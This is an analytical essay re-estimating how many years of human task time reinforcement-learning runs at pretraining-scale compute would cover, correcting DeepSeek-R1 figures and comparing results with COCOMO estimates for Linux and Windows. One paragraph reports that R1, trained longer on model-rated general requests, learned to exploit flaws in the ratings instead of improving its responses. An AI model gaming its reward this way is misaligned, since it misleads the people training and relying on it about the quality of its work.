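Erdil's dollar estimate was much closer than his FLOP estimate. His final estimate for all the training that turned V3 into R1 was about $1 million, about three and a half times the figure DeepSeek later gave. He assumed far too many rollouts, which raised the cost estimate, but also far too high a utilisation, which lowered it, so the two errors largely offset each other. A roughly correct cost estimate is therefore weak evidence that the compute estimate behind it is right.

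### The 600,000 problems

The figure of 600,000 comes from a different stage of training. After the first round of RL on R1, DeepSeek had the resulting model attempt a large set of problems several times each. DeepSeek kept the correct, readable attempts, which left about 600,000 worked solutions, and used them for supervised fine-tuning along with about 200,000 samples of writing, translation and other general work. The 600,000 solutions therefore came out of RL and can't be the tasks the model practised on.

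The samples also cover more than maths. DeepSeek's supplement lists 395,285 samples of maths, 211,129 of code and about 20,500 of science and logic. There are probably fewer distinct problems than samples, since the set can include several correct solutions to the same problem. Erdil had accurately described the set as fine-tuning samples in his article for Epoch AI, a few months before he and his co-authors counted it as RL tasks.

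DeepSeek lists the tasks it did use for RL separately.

| Type of task | Prompts | Scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Maths | 26,000 | Compare the final answer with a reference answer |
| Code | 17,000 | Run the program on hidden tests |
| Science | 22,000 | Check the chosen option |
| Logic | 15,000 | Check the option or number |
| General requests | 66,000 | A separate model rates the response |

The first four types total 80,000 prompts. DeepSeek also mentions 8,000 bug-fixing problems from the code-sharing site GitHub. It is unclear whether the 17,000 include these, so the total could be 88,000.

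The general requests should be counted separately. R1-Zero had no RL on them, and R1 had it only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in its final round of RL. Guo and colleagues kept this part short because, with more training, the model learned to exploit flaws in the ratings instead of giving better responses. Checks against an exact answer or a set of tests are harder to exploit, which is one reason the RL in R1 concentrated on maths, code and logic.

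At the essay's five minutes per task, 80,000 tasks would take about nine months of continuous work, not six years. But the number of tasks is uncertain. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps with 32 questions per step, so it presented a question 332,800 times. Guo and colleagues put this at 1.6 epochs, which implies 208,000 distinct questions, while 80,000 questions would make it 4.2 epochs. DeepSeek may have trained R1-Zero on a larger set than the one it lists, or one of the figures may be wrong. The compute estimate doesn't change, because it depends only on the number of rollouts, but 208,000 tasks at five minutes each would take about two years.

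The old figures also implied an oddly high number of attempts per problem, which a reader could have noticed in June 2025. If R1-Zero made 524 million attempts at 600,000 problems, it attempted each one about 870 times, or almost 14 epochs with groups of 64. The disclosed settings give 67 attempts per question if there were 80,000 questions, and 26 if there were 208,000. Barnett and colleagues said they assumed future runs would use group sizes and epochs like R1's, but their figures described a run that repeated its tasks at least 13 times as often as the real one. The estimates of compute and task time were both too high, so the errors partly cancel when one scales up the ratio between them.

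### How to read a training report

Training reports rarely state how much compute an RL run used. Five numbers are usually enough to estimate it, but each is easy to misread.

1. Distinct prompts. Count only the tasks used in RL, and leave out worked solutions used for fine-tuning. If the run had several stages, count each stage separately.
2. Group size. Check whether the batch size counts questions or rollouts. The word "rollout" can also mislead, because DeepSeek sometimes uses it for a whole round of 8,192 attempts.
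3. Epochs. Multiply the steps by the questions per step and divide by the distinct prompts. If the result differs from the stated number of epochs, at least one figure describes a different dataset or stage.
4. Tokens. Look for the average length over the whole run. The maximum is far too high, and the length at the end is too high if rollouts grew during training.
5. Chip-hours. Note the type of chip, whether the arithmetic used 8 or 16 bits, and which stages the total includes.

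The first four give an estimate of compute from the rollouts, and the fifth gives a ceiling from the hardware. Dividing the estimate by the ceiling gives the utilisation. A result above 100% means an input is wrong, and a result far outside Epoch AI's range of 5 to 20% is a reason to look for a misread number. Erdil's figures give 170% in 16-bit arithmetic, but this check wasn't possible at the time because DeepSeek hadn't yet published the chip-hours.

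Other reports from 2025 allow only half of the test, using either token counts or chip-hours. Microsoft trained Phi-4-reasoning for 90 steps, with 64 problems per step and 8 rollouts per problem, so the model made 46,080 attempts at no more than 5,760 distinct problems. Josh You estimated an average length of 10,000 tokens from the middle of a chart, which gives 460 million tokens and about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. His estimate for Llama-Nemotron Ultra uses only chip-hours and assumes 30% utilisation. At 6%, which seems likely for R1-Zero, the estimate would be about 3 × 10²² FLOP. Comparing chip-hours directly is safer, and Nvidia's RL run used about 1.4 times as many as R1-Zero.

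### Whether R1 still represents current training

The tasks in all these runs were mainly questions that a model answers in a single response. Developers now also train models on agentic tasks, which take many actions with tools, such as searching the web or editing and testing code. R1 provides little evidence about these. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that R1 can't use a search engine or a calculator, and that they did little RL on software engineering because long evaluations slowed training.

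A count of distinct prompts can hide how much training changed in the year between DeepSeek's R1 and V3.2. DeepSeek listed 80,000 reasoning prompts for R1, and V3.2 had about as many for tasks with tools, at 85,000. But a task with tools can take a person much longer than a maths question and require the model to write far more.

Suppose a developer trains a model on 85,000 such tasks for one epoch, with a group size of 16. The model generates 1.4 million rollouts, about a quarter as many as R1-Zero. At 100,000 tokens per rollout, that is 136 billion tokens, about three times R1-Zero's total at 8,000 tokens per rollout. At a million tokens per rollout, Ord's guess for 90-minute tasks, it is 32 times R1-Zero's total. The group size, number of epochs and rollout lengths in this example are assumptions, not figures for V3.2, but they show that the number of tokens per rollout can matter more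 than the number of tasks.

Chip-hours also become harder to interpret. Chips may be idle while a model waits for a web page to load or a test suite to finish, so they can do much less arithmetic in the same number of hours. Developers can reduce this idle time by running many tasks at once and updating the model without waiting for the slowest, which Guo and colleagues proposed for future versions. Utilisation could therefore be lower or higher than R1-Zero's.

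R1-Zero remains a reasonable reference for RL on short questions with checkable answers, and it is unusually well documented. It is a poor reference for the month-long software projects that Barnett and colleagues have in mind. A better one would be an agentic run whose developer had published the number of tasks, the group size, the number of epochs and the average tokens per rollout.

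## Scaling up the reference run and giving the result a range

The simple proportion that Barnett and colleagues used keeps group size, epochs, model size and tokens per human minute at DeepSeek-R1's values. Each of these is likely to change, and a formula lets us vary them one at a time.

### The projection formula

Training compute *C* is task time *T* multiplied by epochs *E*, group size *G*, tokens per human minute *r* and FLOP per token. The last of these is the number of active weights, *P*, multiplied by the FLOP that each active weight needs per token, *k*. Solving for task time gives

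*T* = *C* ÷ (*E* × *G* × *r* × *k* × *P*)

The result is in minutes, and a continuous year has 525,600 of them.

The formula doesn't include task length. At 1,000 tokens per human minute, a five-minute task takes 5,000 tokens and an eight-hour task takes 480,000. A fixed budget covers 1/96 as many of the long tasks, but the total task time is the same. Moving from maths questions to software projects therefore changes the projection only if it also changes *r* or another input.

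Doubling any of the five quantities in the denominator halves the task time. For example, the same compute covers less task time with a larger model because each token takes more compute. This doesn't imply that larger models learn faster, since the formula has no term for how much the model learns.

### The original figure and the corrected one

The six years of task time in the essay by Barnett and colleagues are rounded from 5.7 years. That figure becomes 5,700 years when compute rises from 6 × 10²³ to 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

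According to DeepSeek's later disclosures, there were 80,000 reasoning tasks, which would take 0.76 years at five minutes each. If the chips ran at 30% utilisation, R1-Zero used 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP, and the projection becomes about 4,200 years. This is close to the original projection, even though the essay overstated task time by a factor of 7.5 and compute by a factor of 5.5. The projection uses only the ratio between the two, so the errors nearly cancel.

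They cancel only if utilisation was near 30%. At 5%, the same chip-hours produce 1.8 × 10²² FLOP and the projection rises to about 25,000 years. In his article for Epoch AI, Erdil considered utilisation of around 5% and called it unrealistic. But the best estimate for R1-Zero, 2 × 10²² FLOP, implies utilisation only slightly above 5%.

| Reference task time | Reference compute | Basis | Years at 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
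|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7 years | 6 × 10²³ | June 2025 essay | 5,700 |
| 0.76 years | 1.1 × 10²³ | 80,000 tasks, 30% utilisation | 4,200 |
| 0.76 years | 2 × 10²² | 80,000 tasks, best estimate of compute | 23,000 |
| 0.76 years | 1.8 × 10²² | 80,000 tasks, 5% utilisation | 25,000 |
| 2.0 years | 2 × 10²² | 208,000 tasks, best estimate of compute | 59,000 |
| 0.76 years | 6.3 × 10²¹ | 80,000 tasks, 4,000 tokens per rollout | 72,000 |

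The fifth row uses the number of distinct questions implied by DeepSeek's statement that R1-Zero trained for 1.6 epochs. With the best available figures, the simple proportion gives between 20,000 and 60,000 years, several times the published estimate. But this result assumes a run that uses 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train a model with 37 billion active weights, which no laboratory is likely to do.

### Changing the model and the settings

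Consider a run with the same budget on a model with 100 billion active weights, at 8 FLOP per weight per token and 1,000 tokens per human minute. With a group size of 16 and two epochs, the formula gives

6 × 10²⁶ ÷ (2 × 16 × 1,000 × 8 × 10¹¹) ≈ 2.3 × 10¹⁰ minutes ≈ 45,000 years

With a group size of 64 and five epochs, the model attempts each task 320 times instead of 32, and the estimate falls from 45,000 years to about 4,500. Both settings are plausible, and the tenfold difference between their results is as large as the rounding to "10,000" was meant to allow. The next table starts from the 45,000-year case and changes one input at a time.

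| Change | Task time in continuous years |
|---|---|
| None | 45,000 |
| Group size 64 instead of 16 | 11,000 |
| Five epochs instead of two | 18,000 |
| 300 billion active weights instead of 100 billion | 15,000 |
| 16 FLOP per weight per token instead of 8 | 22,000 |
| 5,000 tokens per human minute instead of 1,000 | 9,000 |
| 200 tokens per human minute instead of 1,000 | 220,000 |

Even 100 billion active weights may be too few for this budget. The target of 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP is supposed to match the compute used for pretraining. At the usual 6 FLOP per weight per token, a model with 100 billion active weights would need a quadrillion tokens to use that much compute, about 30 times as many as DeepSeek-V4 was trained on. With DeepSeek-V4's 33 trillion tokens, the model would need about 3 trillion active weights.

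If RL really does match pretraining, model size drops out altogether. Pretraining on *D* tokens takes 6 × *P* × *D* FLOP, and substituting this for *C* gives

*T* = 6 × *D* ÷ (*E* × *G* × *r* × *k*)

With 33 trillion tokens of text, 32 attempts per task, 1,000 tokens per human minute and 8 FLOP per weight per token, parity implies about 1,500 years of task time, regardless of model size. With 100 trillion tokens of text, it implies 4,500 years. If developers make 320 attempts per task, the two figures fall to 150 and 450 years. Parity therefore implies less task time than the headline figure, unless developers make very few attempts per task. It is hard to say how much less, because the leading American laboratories don't publish the size of their largest models or the amount of text they train on.

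### Group size on long tasks

R1-Zero used groups of 16 attempts on short questions, but each extra attempt takes more time and compute on long agentic tasks. In the *Selective Rollout* (2026) experiments, one attempt at a task of 20 to 30 steps takes minutes, and making eight or sixteen attempts per task takes up about 95% of the training time. *QwenGyre* (2026) deals with rollouts that last hours and include hundreds of interactions, so one slow attempt can hold up its group long after the others have finished.

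Most published agentic runs use groups no larger than R1-Zero's. *SWE-RM* (2025) used 16 rollouts per problem to train a software-engineering agent, and *QUEST* (2026) used eight for a research agent. *FC-SWE* (2026) starts with eight attempts at each software task and can add up to eight more when attempts fail. *SWE-growth* (2026) used four, and doubling that to eight in a test brought only modest gains.

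In *T1*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a model to work in a Linux terminal, where the longest tasks took more than 300 tool calls. Instead of using groups, they made one attempt per task in each of three epochs and judged it with a second network, as RL methods did before GRPO. The model's success rate on a held-out terminal benchmark rose from 49.4% to 64.0%. They argue that groups reduce the number of distinct tasks in each step in proportion to the group size, so on long tasks, repeating each task directly reduces variety. *Li²SAO* (2026) also applies a single-rollout method to coding agents.

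Yang and colleagues first tried GRPO on the same tasks and hardware. Its success rate was 51.7% at both step 10 and step 20. Two early checkpoints are weak evidence that training on groups of attempts fails on long tasks, and other teams have trained agents successfully this way. But the result shows that a developer can get large gains from three attempts per task, far fewer than the 67 that R1-Zero would have made at each of 80,000 questions.

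The second network was as large as the model itself in this case, and having it read and learn from every token roughly doubles the arithmetic, so *k* rises from 8 to about 16. With three attempts per task and the other inputs from the 45,000-year case, the projection becomes about 240,000 years. Changing the algorithm can therefore shift the projection more than any of the corrections to R1's figures.

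There are also reasons to use larger groups. *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026) used 32 attempts at each of 90 tasks per step to train agents in AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday apps. When only one attempt in a group of *n* succeeds, its advantage is *n* − 1 times as large as that of each failure. The update from a hard task then depends almost entirely on whether that one lucky attempt happened. When groups are small, nearly all the useful updates from hard tasks come from groups with a single success. Larger groups more often contain several successes, which makes the updates steadier.

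In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, the best group size rose with the compute budget, then levelled off at about 512 on maths problems that their model could already solve fairly often. On harder problems it levelled off earlier, because additional attempts went to problems the model almost never solved. In *GlyphBench* (2026), groups of 32 did better than groups of 512 at the game Snake over the same 25,600 rollouts, scoring 0.824 to 0.585 on the easy version. Smaller groups also meant more updates to the weights, so this experiment can't separate the effect of group size from the effect of more updates.

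| Run | Type of task | Rollouts per task each time |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Short questions | 16 |
| *SWE-RM* | Software engineering | 16 |
| *QUEST* | Research | 8 |
| *FC-SWE* | Software engineering | 8, up to 16 after failures |
| *SWE-growth* | Software repair | 4, with a test of 8 |
| *Explore More, Drift Less* | Simulated apps | 32 |
| Yang and colleagues | Linux terminal | 1 |

These runs are a guide to what research teams do with limited budgets. The models in *SWE-RM*, *FC-SWE* and T1 have between 3 and 10 billion active weights. A laboratory with thousands of times more compute may well choose larger groups, which Cheng and colleagues' results support. One guess, in a post on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, is that a laboratory might make 100 to 1,000 attempts at a hard software task, at 10 cents to a dollar each. A commenter replied that the resulting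 cost was too low by a factor of ten to a hundred.

Erdil and colleagues based their group size of 64 on DeepSeek-R1, which no longer supports that figure, although 64 could still be right for larger budgets.

### Epochs

Reusing tasks seems to have little effect on performance at first. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) tested this on maths problems by keeping the total amount of training fixed while shrinking the problem set, so that each problem came up more often. Performance depended mainly on the total number of training steps, and moderate repetition did little harm.

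This has a limit. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, models trained on 500 problems overfitted: they kept improving on those problems while getting worse on others. This happened at group sizes that still helped when there were 6,000 problems. Tasks also become less useful as the model improves. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees said that a developer might discard a task once the model solves it about 70% of the time. Other tasks are impossible at first and become useful only later, so a single number of epochs for a whole run is an average over tasks that were used very different numbers of times.

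Two or three epochs therefore seem a reasonable central assumption for a large and varied set of tasks, though developers have a reason to repeat expensive tasks more. Erdil and colleagues assume five uses per task, but *E* should include only the uses within the projected run, so a case with five epochs and a group size of 64 probably overstates the repetition in a single run.

### Tokens per human minute

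R1-Zero generated between 800 and 1,600 tokens for each minute a person would need to do the same task, if its rollouts averaged 4,000 to 8,000 tokens and its tasks would take a person five minutes. For agentic tasks, Erdil and colleagues reported in August 2025 that transcripts averaged about 20,000 tokens on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, and about 100,000 on the tasks leading laboratories were then using. They expected the latter average to reach half a million within another year, at a growth rate of fivefold a year.

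This growth lowers the projection only if transcripts are lengthening faster than the time people need for the tasks. Suppose a 20,000-token task takes a person half an hour, or about 670 tokens per human minute. If a 500,000-token task takes eight hours, the rate is 1,040, which is not much higher. If it takes two hours, the rate is 4,200, and the same compute covers about a sixth as much task time as it would at 670.

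Model speed gives a rough check on estimates of tokens per task. METR, a research organisation that times people and AI agents on the same tasks, reports in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that agents are typically several times faster than people. A model writing 50 tokens a second produces 3,000 a minute, so an agent that writes at this speed throughout and works three times faster than a person produces 1,000 tokens for each minute the person would need. Ord's guess of a million tokens for a 90-minute task implies about 11,000 tokens for each of those minutes, and a model writing 50 tokens a second would need more than five hours to produce them. Faster chips or several agents working in parallel could reach that rate, and failed attempts may run until they hit a limit, but 11,000 looks like the upper end for tokens that a model writes itself.

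The lower end could be well under 1,000 tokens per minute of human time. Yang and colleagues mention rollouts in which the model makes tens of tool calls and writes roughly 10,000 tokens. They don't report human times, but if a person needed an hour for such a task, the rate would be about 170 tokens per minute.

However, an agent also reads a great deal. The output of its tools, such as file contents and error messages, enters the transcript, and the chips process it during the rollout and again during the update. The algorithm doesn't train the model to produce these tokens, but they take nearly as much arithmetic as the ones the model writes. An estimate of compute has to include them, either by counting them in *r* or by raising *k*. The rollouts in *QwenGyre* run to about a million tokens, counting both kinds, so dividing that total by human minutes would give a much higher rate than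 using only the written tokens.

The rate also changes within a run. In *SWE-MILE* (2026), rollouts became longer in the middle and late stages of training, mainly because the method gave difficult tasks more retries. Other techniques shorten rollouts. *SPROUT* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) saves intermediate states and restarts failed attempts from a promising point instead of from the beginning. On long coding tasks, this solved more problems than independent attempts while using 32 to 52% of the tokens. If laboratories adopt such methods widely, the same compute will cover more task time.

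Some of the compute goes to rollouts that are never used to update the model. Yang and colleagues start more rollouts than they need and cancel the slowest to avoid waiting for them. In one step they cancelled 48 of 561. Slow rollouts tend to come from particular kinds of task, so the tasks that train the model may be shorter on average than the tasks in the whole set. If so, a developer who reports the task time of the whole set would overstate the length of the tasks the model learned from.

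### Combining the uncertainties

To give the result a range, we have to judge how far each input could be from its central value. Suppose that target compute, attempts per task (*G* × *E*) and tokens per human minute could each be five times higher or lower, and model size three times higher or lower. Five times more target compute is about one year of growth at the recent rate. Five times less allows for a laboratory that spends as much on reinforcement learning as on pretraining but gets fewer FLOP for the money. This is a real possibility for agentic tasks. In an experiment described in *PEARL* (2026), generating rollouts took 81.8% of the running time even with four times as many chips as the updates had, and such a mismatch leaves the update chips idle.

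If every input were at its worst value at once, the answer would be off by 5 × 5 × 5 × 3 = 375, and 6,000 years could mean anything from 16 years to more than two million. That is far too pessimistic, because independent errors rarely all point the same way. The usual approach is to treat each input as lognormal, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve, so that being five times too high is as likely as being five times too low. Multiplying the inputs adds their logarithms, and for independent inputs the spreads combine as the square root of the sum of squares:

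√(3 × (ln 5)² + (ln 3)²) = √(3 × 2.59 + 1.21) ≈ 3.0

The combined factor is e³·⁰, or about 20, so an estimate of 6,000 years has a range of 300 to 120,000 years. If each input's range had a 90% chance of containing the true value, the combined range does too.

We can use the same assumptions to assess the claim that 10,000 years is probably the correct order of magnitude. On a logarithmic scale, figures between about 3,200 and 32,000 years round to 10,000. With a central estimate of 6,000 years and the range above, there is about a 46% chance that the true figure falls in that interval, so 10,000 may well be the correct order of magnitude, but the evidence doesn't make it more likely than not.

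The central estimate is also debatable. R1-Zero's corrected figures give 23,000 years, or about 8,400 for a model with 100 billion active weights. The calculation from pretraining text gives 1,500 to 4,500 years with 32 attempts per task. A central estimate in the thousands of years is therefore sensible, though the original calculation reached it partly by luck.

A factor of five is probably too small for attempts per task. The number is three in T1 and 320 in Erdil and colleagues' calculation, which differ by a factor of more than 100, or about ten either way from their geometric midpoint. Using ten instead of five widens the combined factor from 20 to 30, which gives a range of 200 to 180,000 years.

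### When inputs move together

The calculation so far assumes that the inputs are independent, but in practice several are correlated. Laboratories with larger budgets train larger models, and since compute raises the task time while model size lowers it, the two partly offset each other. Large groups of long rollouts take a lot of compute, so a high *r* tends to come with a low *G*, and these effects also offset each other.

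A link in the other direction would widen the range. A laboratory with plenty of compute and few tasks may use larger groups and also let the model think for longer on each attempt, both of which lower the task time.

The table uses a moderate correlation of 0.5, positive or negative, between the logarithms of the linked inputs. A correlation of 1 would mean that the logarithms rose and fell together in exact proportion.

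| Relation between inputs | Combined factor | Range around 6,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| All independent | 20 | 300 to 120,000 |
| Larger budgets go with larger models | 15 | 400 to 88,000 |
| Longer rollouts go with fewer attempts | 12.5 | 480 to 75,000 |
| Both of these | 8.6 | 700 to 51,000 |
| Longer rollouts go with more attempts | 30 | 200 to 180,000 |

The links that narrow the range have better support. Budget and model size are linked through how developers plan pretraining, and the compute needed for long rollouts already appears to keep groups small in published runs. Cheng and colleagues' finding adds another offsetting link, because if a larger budget favours larger groups, some of the extra compute goes to repeated attempts at the same tasks instead of new ones. A combined factor of about 10 is defensible, but it depends on correlations that nobody has measured in a large run.

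### The most useful measurement

If the inputs are independent, learning the exact value of either attempts per task or tokens per human minute would reduce the combined factor from 20 to 12.5, while learning the model size would reduce it only to 16. The most useful single disclosure would cover both attempts and tokens: all the tokens a laboratory's model processed during RL, divided by the total human minutes in its distinct tasks. This ratio equals *E* × *G* × *r*. For R1-Zero, it is about 106,000 tokens per human minute, counting only the tokens the model wrote. The two cases with 100 billion active weights assume 32,000 and 320,000. Knowing the ratio for a recent agentic run would reduce the combined factor to 7, for a range of about 860 to 42,000 years around the same centre.

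Outsiders can already begin to measure *r*. Redwood Research has used METR's token counts to compare the cost of running a model on each task with the cost of paying a person to do it. Ord used a METR chart for GPT-5 to study how the hourly cost of agents changes over time, but Redwood Research argues that his method greatly overestimates it. METR's token counts could also show whether tokens per human minute rise with task length. Prices are unsuitable for this because they also depend on the model and the provider. Test rollouts may still differ from training rollouts, because developers choose training tasks that the model often fails.

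The human completion times used in the ratio are uncertain too. METR has no reliable times for some of its tasks and relies on experts' estimates or times recorded during quality checks. If the estimated times were twice the real ones, the calculated *r* would be half its true value and the projected task time would double.

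## Human time per task and the comparison with large software projects

Researchers can estimate how long a task takes people by paying skilled people to do it and timing them, by asking an expert to guess, or by assuming the same time for every task. Barnett and colleagues assumed five minutes for each of DeepSeek-R1's problems and did not say why.

A single figure for time per task works well only if the tasks are about equally long. R1's 80,000 reasoning tasks included 17,000 programming problems. If every task takes a person five minutes, the total is 0.76 continuous years. If the programming problems take half an hour each instead, the total rises to 1.6 years, and these problems account for 62% of the time but only a fifth of the tasks. The total therefore depends most on the times for long tasks, which are also the hardest to measure.

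### Timing people at work

METR needs to know how long tasks take people in order to calculate a model's time horizon, which is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) describes how METR timed its first set of 170 tasks, which range from choices that take about a second to software projects that take up to 30 hours.

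The estimates of human time draw on more than 800 timed attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. Professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, attempted the longer tasks. They worked in the same computer environment as the AI agents, and their screens were recorded to prevent cheating. They earned bonuses for succeeding and for being faster than the others.

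The time for a task is normally the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours (the square root of 1 × 4), while the ordinary average is two and a half. Kwa and colleagues chose the geometric mean because it predicts the models' success better. Task time, however, is a total, so the ordinary average is more appropriate. It gives the hours an employer would pay for if many people did the task. On these tasks, it would be about 25% higher than the geometric mean.

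Leaving out the failures probably makes hard tasks look shorter than they are, because the people who finish a hard task tend to be the fast ones. Of the 558 attempts at the longer tasks, 286 succeeded. The bias is greatest on the longest tasks, where the success rate was often below half. Kwa and colleagues still had a good reason to exclude the failures. People often failed for reasons that don't apply to a model, such as boredom, and the pay scheme rewarded them for giving up early and moving on to something easier.

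Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between 25% and 75% of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. If the same were true of maths problems, five minutes recorded for a problem could include anywhere from just over one minute of maths to nearly four.

For 21 tasks in the first set, the researchers had no human times, so they used estimates. *Think Fast* (2026), which reuses some of METR's tasks, describes such estimates as forecasts by the task's creator. One creator, who wrote *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, is sceptical of them. He explains that nobody completed his task under timed conditions, so its estimate was based mainly on the hours one playtester reported.

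A larger share of the human times for long tasks are now estimates, not measurements. METR (2026) expanded the set to 228 tasks in January 2026, raising the number that take people eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. It had measured human times for only 5 of the 31, compared with 6 of the earlier 14. It also revised the human times of 26 existing tasks.

The human time required is an obstacle to measuring more month-long tasks. The 2,529 hours behind the first set would cover only about 16 attempts at 160-hour tasks. Three attempts at each of 100 such tasks would take 48,000 hours, or 24 person-years, and many of the attempts would fail. Projections of task time for month-long software projects will therefore have to rely on estimates for nearly all the projects.

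### How familiarity changes the time

How long a person takes also depends on how well they know the code. SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark of real software bugs, includes estimates of how long each fix would take an engineer who had already spent a few hours learning the code. Kwa and colleagues gave four of the bugs rated at under 15 minutes to contractors who were new to the code, and the fixes took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. The geometric mean is 33 minutes, compared with the 3.9 minutes the researchers had derived from the rating. Two bugs rated at one to four hours took an average of 132 minutes, close to the expected 120. This suggests that learning the code adds a roughly fixed amount of time, which matters much more on a short task.

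A comparison in one of METR's own code repositories showed larger differences between contractors and maintainers, the people who look after the code.

| Issue | Maintainer | Contractor | Contractor's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 minutes | 81 minutes | Ready to merge |
| 8 | 20 minutes | 113 minutes | Needed changes first |
| 9-2 | 5 minutes | 69 minutes | Ready to merge (slightly different version) |
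| 11 | 5 minutes | 93 minutes | Usable, with small flaws |

The maintainers took 35 minutes in total and the contractors took almost six hours, ten times as long. Four issues are too few to establish a general ratio, but it is unsurprising that the maintainers were faster.

The AI agents' success on these issues was consistent with the contractors' times, not the maintainers', presumably because a model also starts without knowing the code. Outsiders' times are therefore the better guide to how hard a training task is for a model. But people who know the code do most of the work on large software projects, so comparing outsiders' times on training tasks with the labour behind such a project makes the tasks look larger than they are.

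### COCOMO and Red Hat Linux 7.1

Barnett and colleagues compare their figure of 10,000 years with Windows Server 2008, the video game GTA V and Red Hat Linux 7.1. They say each took on the order of 10,000 years of human effort, but their post cites no source for any of the three.

*More Than a Gigabuck* (Wheeler, 2001) gives a detailed estimate for Red Hat. Wheeler counted 30,152,114 lines of source code in version 7.1, leaving out blank lines, comments, duplicate files and any code he could identify as automatically generated. He estimated that writing it would take 7,956 person-years, so "on the order of 10,000" is a fair description if the years are person-years.

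The estimate comes from a formula, because nobody had recorded the hours. The formula belongs to the Constructive Cost Model (COCOMO), which the software engineer Barry Boehm published in 1981. COCOMO predicts effort from the size of a program, using parameters derived from past projects. Wheeler used its basic version:

person-months = 2.4 × (thousands of lines)¹·⁰⁵

The largest component of Red Hat 7.1 was the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, with about 2,437 thousand lines of code. Raising 2,437 to the power 1.05 gives about 3,600. Multiplying by 2.4 gives 8,640 person-months, or 720 person-years.

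Because the exponent is slightly above 1, a large program needs more work per line than a small one, and doubling the code multiplies the effort by 2.07. The estimate therefore depends on how the code is divided into programs. Wheeler applied the formula to each package's directory separately and added up the results, assuming that separate teams had developed the packages. Applying it once to all 30 million lines would have given about 10,100 person-years.

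The formula covers design, programming, testing, management and documentation, but not the planning that comes before design. It estimates the effort a company would need to build the same software from scratch by conventional methods, which may differ considerably from the time the contributors actually spent. The total works out to about 3,800 lines per person-year, or two lines an hour.

In a later post, *Estimating the Total Development Cost of a Linux Distribution*, Wheeler wrote that measuring developers' time directly would be by far the best method, but that few developers would answer a survey. He also agreed that counting lines understates the effort, because it misses code that developers wrote and later deleted, and alternatives that lost out to a better version.

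Red Hat 7.1 is also an odd example of a "major project" because it is a distribution, an operating system packaged with a large collection of programs. Its parts came from many independent groups, and it included two main desktop environments, two word processors and two spreadsheets. The kernel, its largest component, accounts for only 9% of the estimated effort.

### Larger totals from the same formula

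The size of a distribution depends heavily on what its makers include. Wheeler estimated that Red Hat Linux 6.2, released about a year before 7.1, took 4,500 person-years to develop. In *Estimating the Total Development Cost of a Linux Distribution*, McPherson, Proffitt and Hale-Evans (2008) used his software to count the code in Fedora 9, a direct descendant released seven years after 7.1. They found 204.5 million lines and estimated 59,390 person-years. They counted all 5,547 packages in the public archive, including large programs missing from the earlier distribution, such as the office suite OpenOffice.

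Estimates for Debian, another distribution, show a similar spread. *Estimating development costs* (Wheeler, posting as dwheeler, 2006) cited an estimate of over 14,000 person-years for version 2.2, which had 55 million lines. A reader replied with preliminary figures of 229 million lines and 59,537 person-years for version 3.1. The same formula therefore gives estimates from 4,500 to 60,000 person-years for a Linux distribution.

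In *A $5 Billion Value* (2015), Licquia and McPherson estimated 41,192 person-years of work for the collaborative projects of the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects. They counted 115,013,302 lines of code, not including the Linux kernel. Their estimate isn't directly comparable with the others, because they applied the formula once to the whole total. Applying it separately to the 17 projects they list gives about 39,000 person-years. That may still be too high, because two projects that contain 90% of the code could be divided further. Tizen is an entire operating system for phones and other devices, and Code Aurora Forum recreates many complete projects.

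The formula's constants can change the result more than the way the code is divided. McPherson and colleagues also estimated the Fedora 9 kernel on its own, using constants that Wheeler had proposed for such complex code (4.65 instead of 2.4, and an exponent of 1.12). They got 7,557 person-years for 6.8 million lines, while the basic formula gives about 2,100. Their estimate for the kernel alone is nearly as high as the basic formula's estimate for all of Red Hat 7.1.

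### Windows by two methods

COCOMO estimates for Windows can be compared with the size of the teams. The HFT Guy's blog post *What takes longer to build, Windows or the Great Pyramid?* reproduces figures from the book *The Build Master* for each release from Windows NT 3.1 in July 1993 to Windows Server 2003 in April 2003. Windows Server 2003 had 2,000 developers, 2,400 testers and 50 million lines of code.

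The blogger used COCOMO's hardest setting, which has a multiplier of 2.8 and an exponent of 1.2. For 50 million lines of code, that setting gives about 101,600 person-years. Wheeler's constants give about 17,200 person-years for the same code, or about a sixth as much.

The team sizes provide a check that doesn't depend on lines of code. Multiplying the number of developers and testers at each release by the time since the previous release gives about 27,400 person-years for the whole decade. This is probably a little high, because the teams were smaller than their final size for most of each interval. Using the team sizes at the start of each interval instead gives about 18,500. Neither figure includes work before July 1993, or anyone who was not a developer or tester, such as managers and designers. Even so, they suggest that 101,600 person-years is far too high.

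They also give some support to Barnett and colleagues, if "a project" means one release. By this method, Windows 2000 took 5,100 to 10,600 person-years. Windows Server 2008 came out about five years after Windows Server 2003, so a constant team of 4,400 would have spent about 22,000 person-years on it. If all the earlier work since 1993 also counts, the total is 40,000 to 50,000. So 10,000 person-years for Windows Server 2008 is possible but looks low.

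No comparable data are available here for GTA V, but the claimed 10,000 person-years must be years of full-time work. That is 2,000 people working full-time for five years. If each year instead counted every hour, day and night, the game would have needed 8,760 full-time people over the same five years, which is hard to believe of any video game.

### Two kinds of year

The Mechanize projection is in continuous years, but the software figures are in person-years. A continuous year equals 4.38 person-years of 2,000 hours each. Kwa and colleagues use a nearly identical person-year of 2,004 hours, based on a working month of 167 hours. The 6,000 years from the Mechanize calculation are therefore about 26,000 person-years, over three times the estimate for Red Hat 7.1. The rounded figure of 10,000 years becomes 43,800 person-years, five and a half times the Red Hat estimate.

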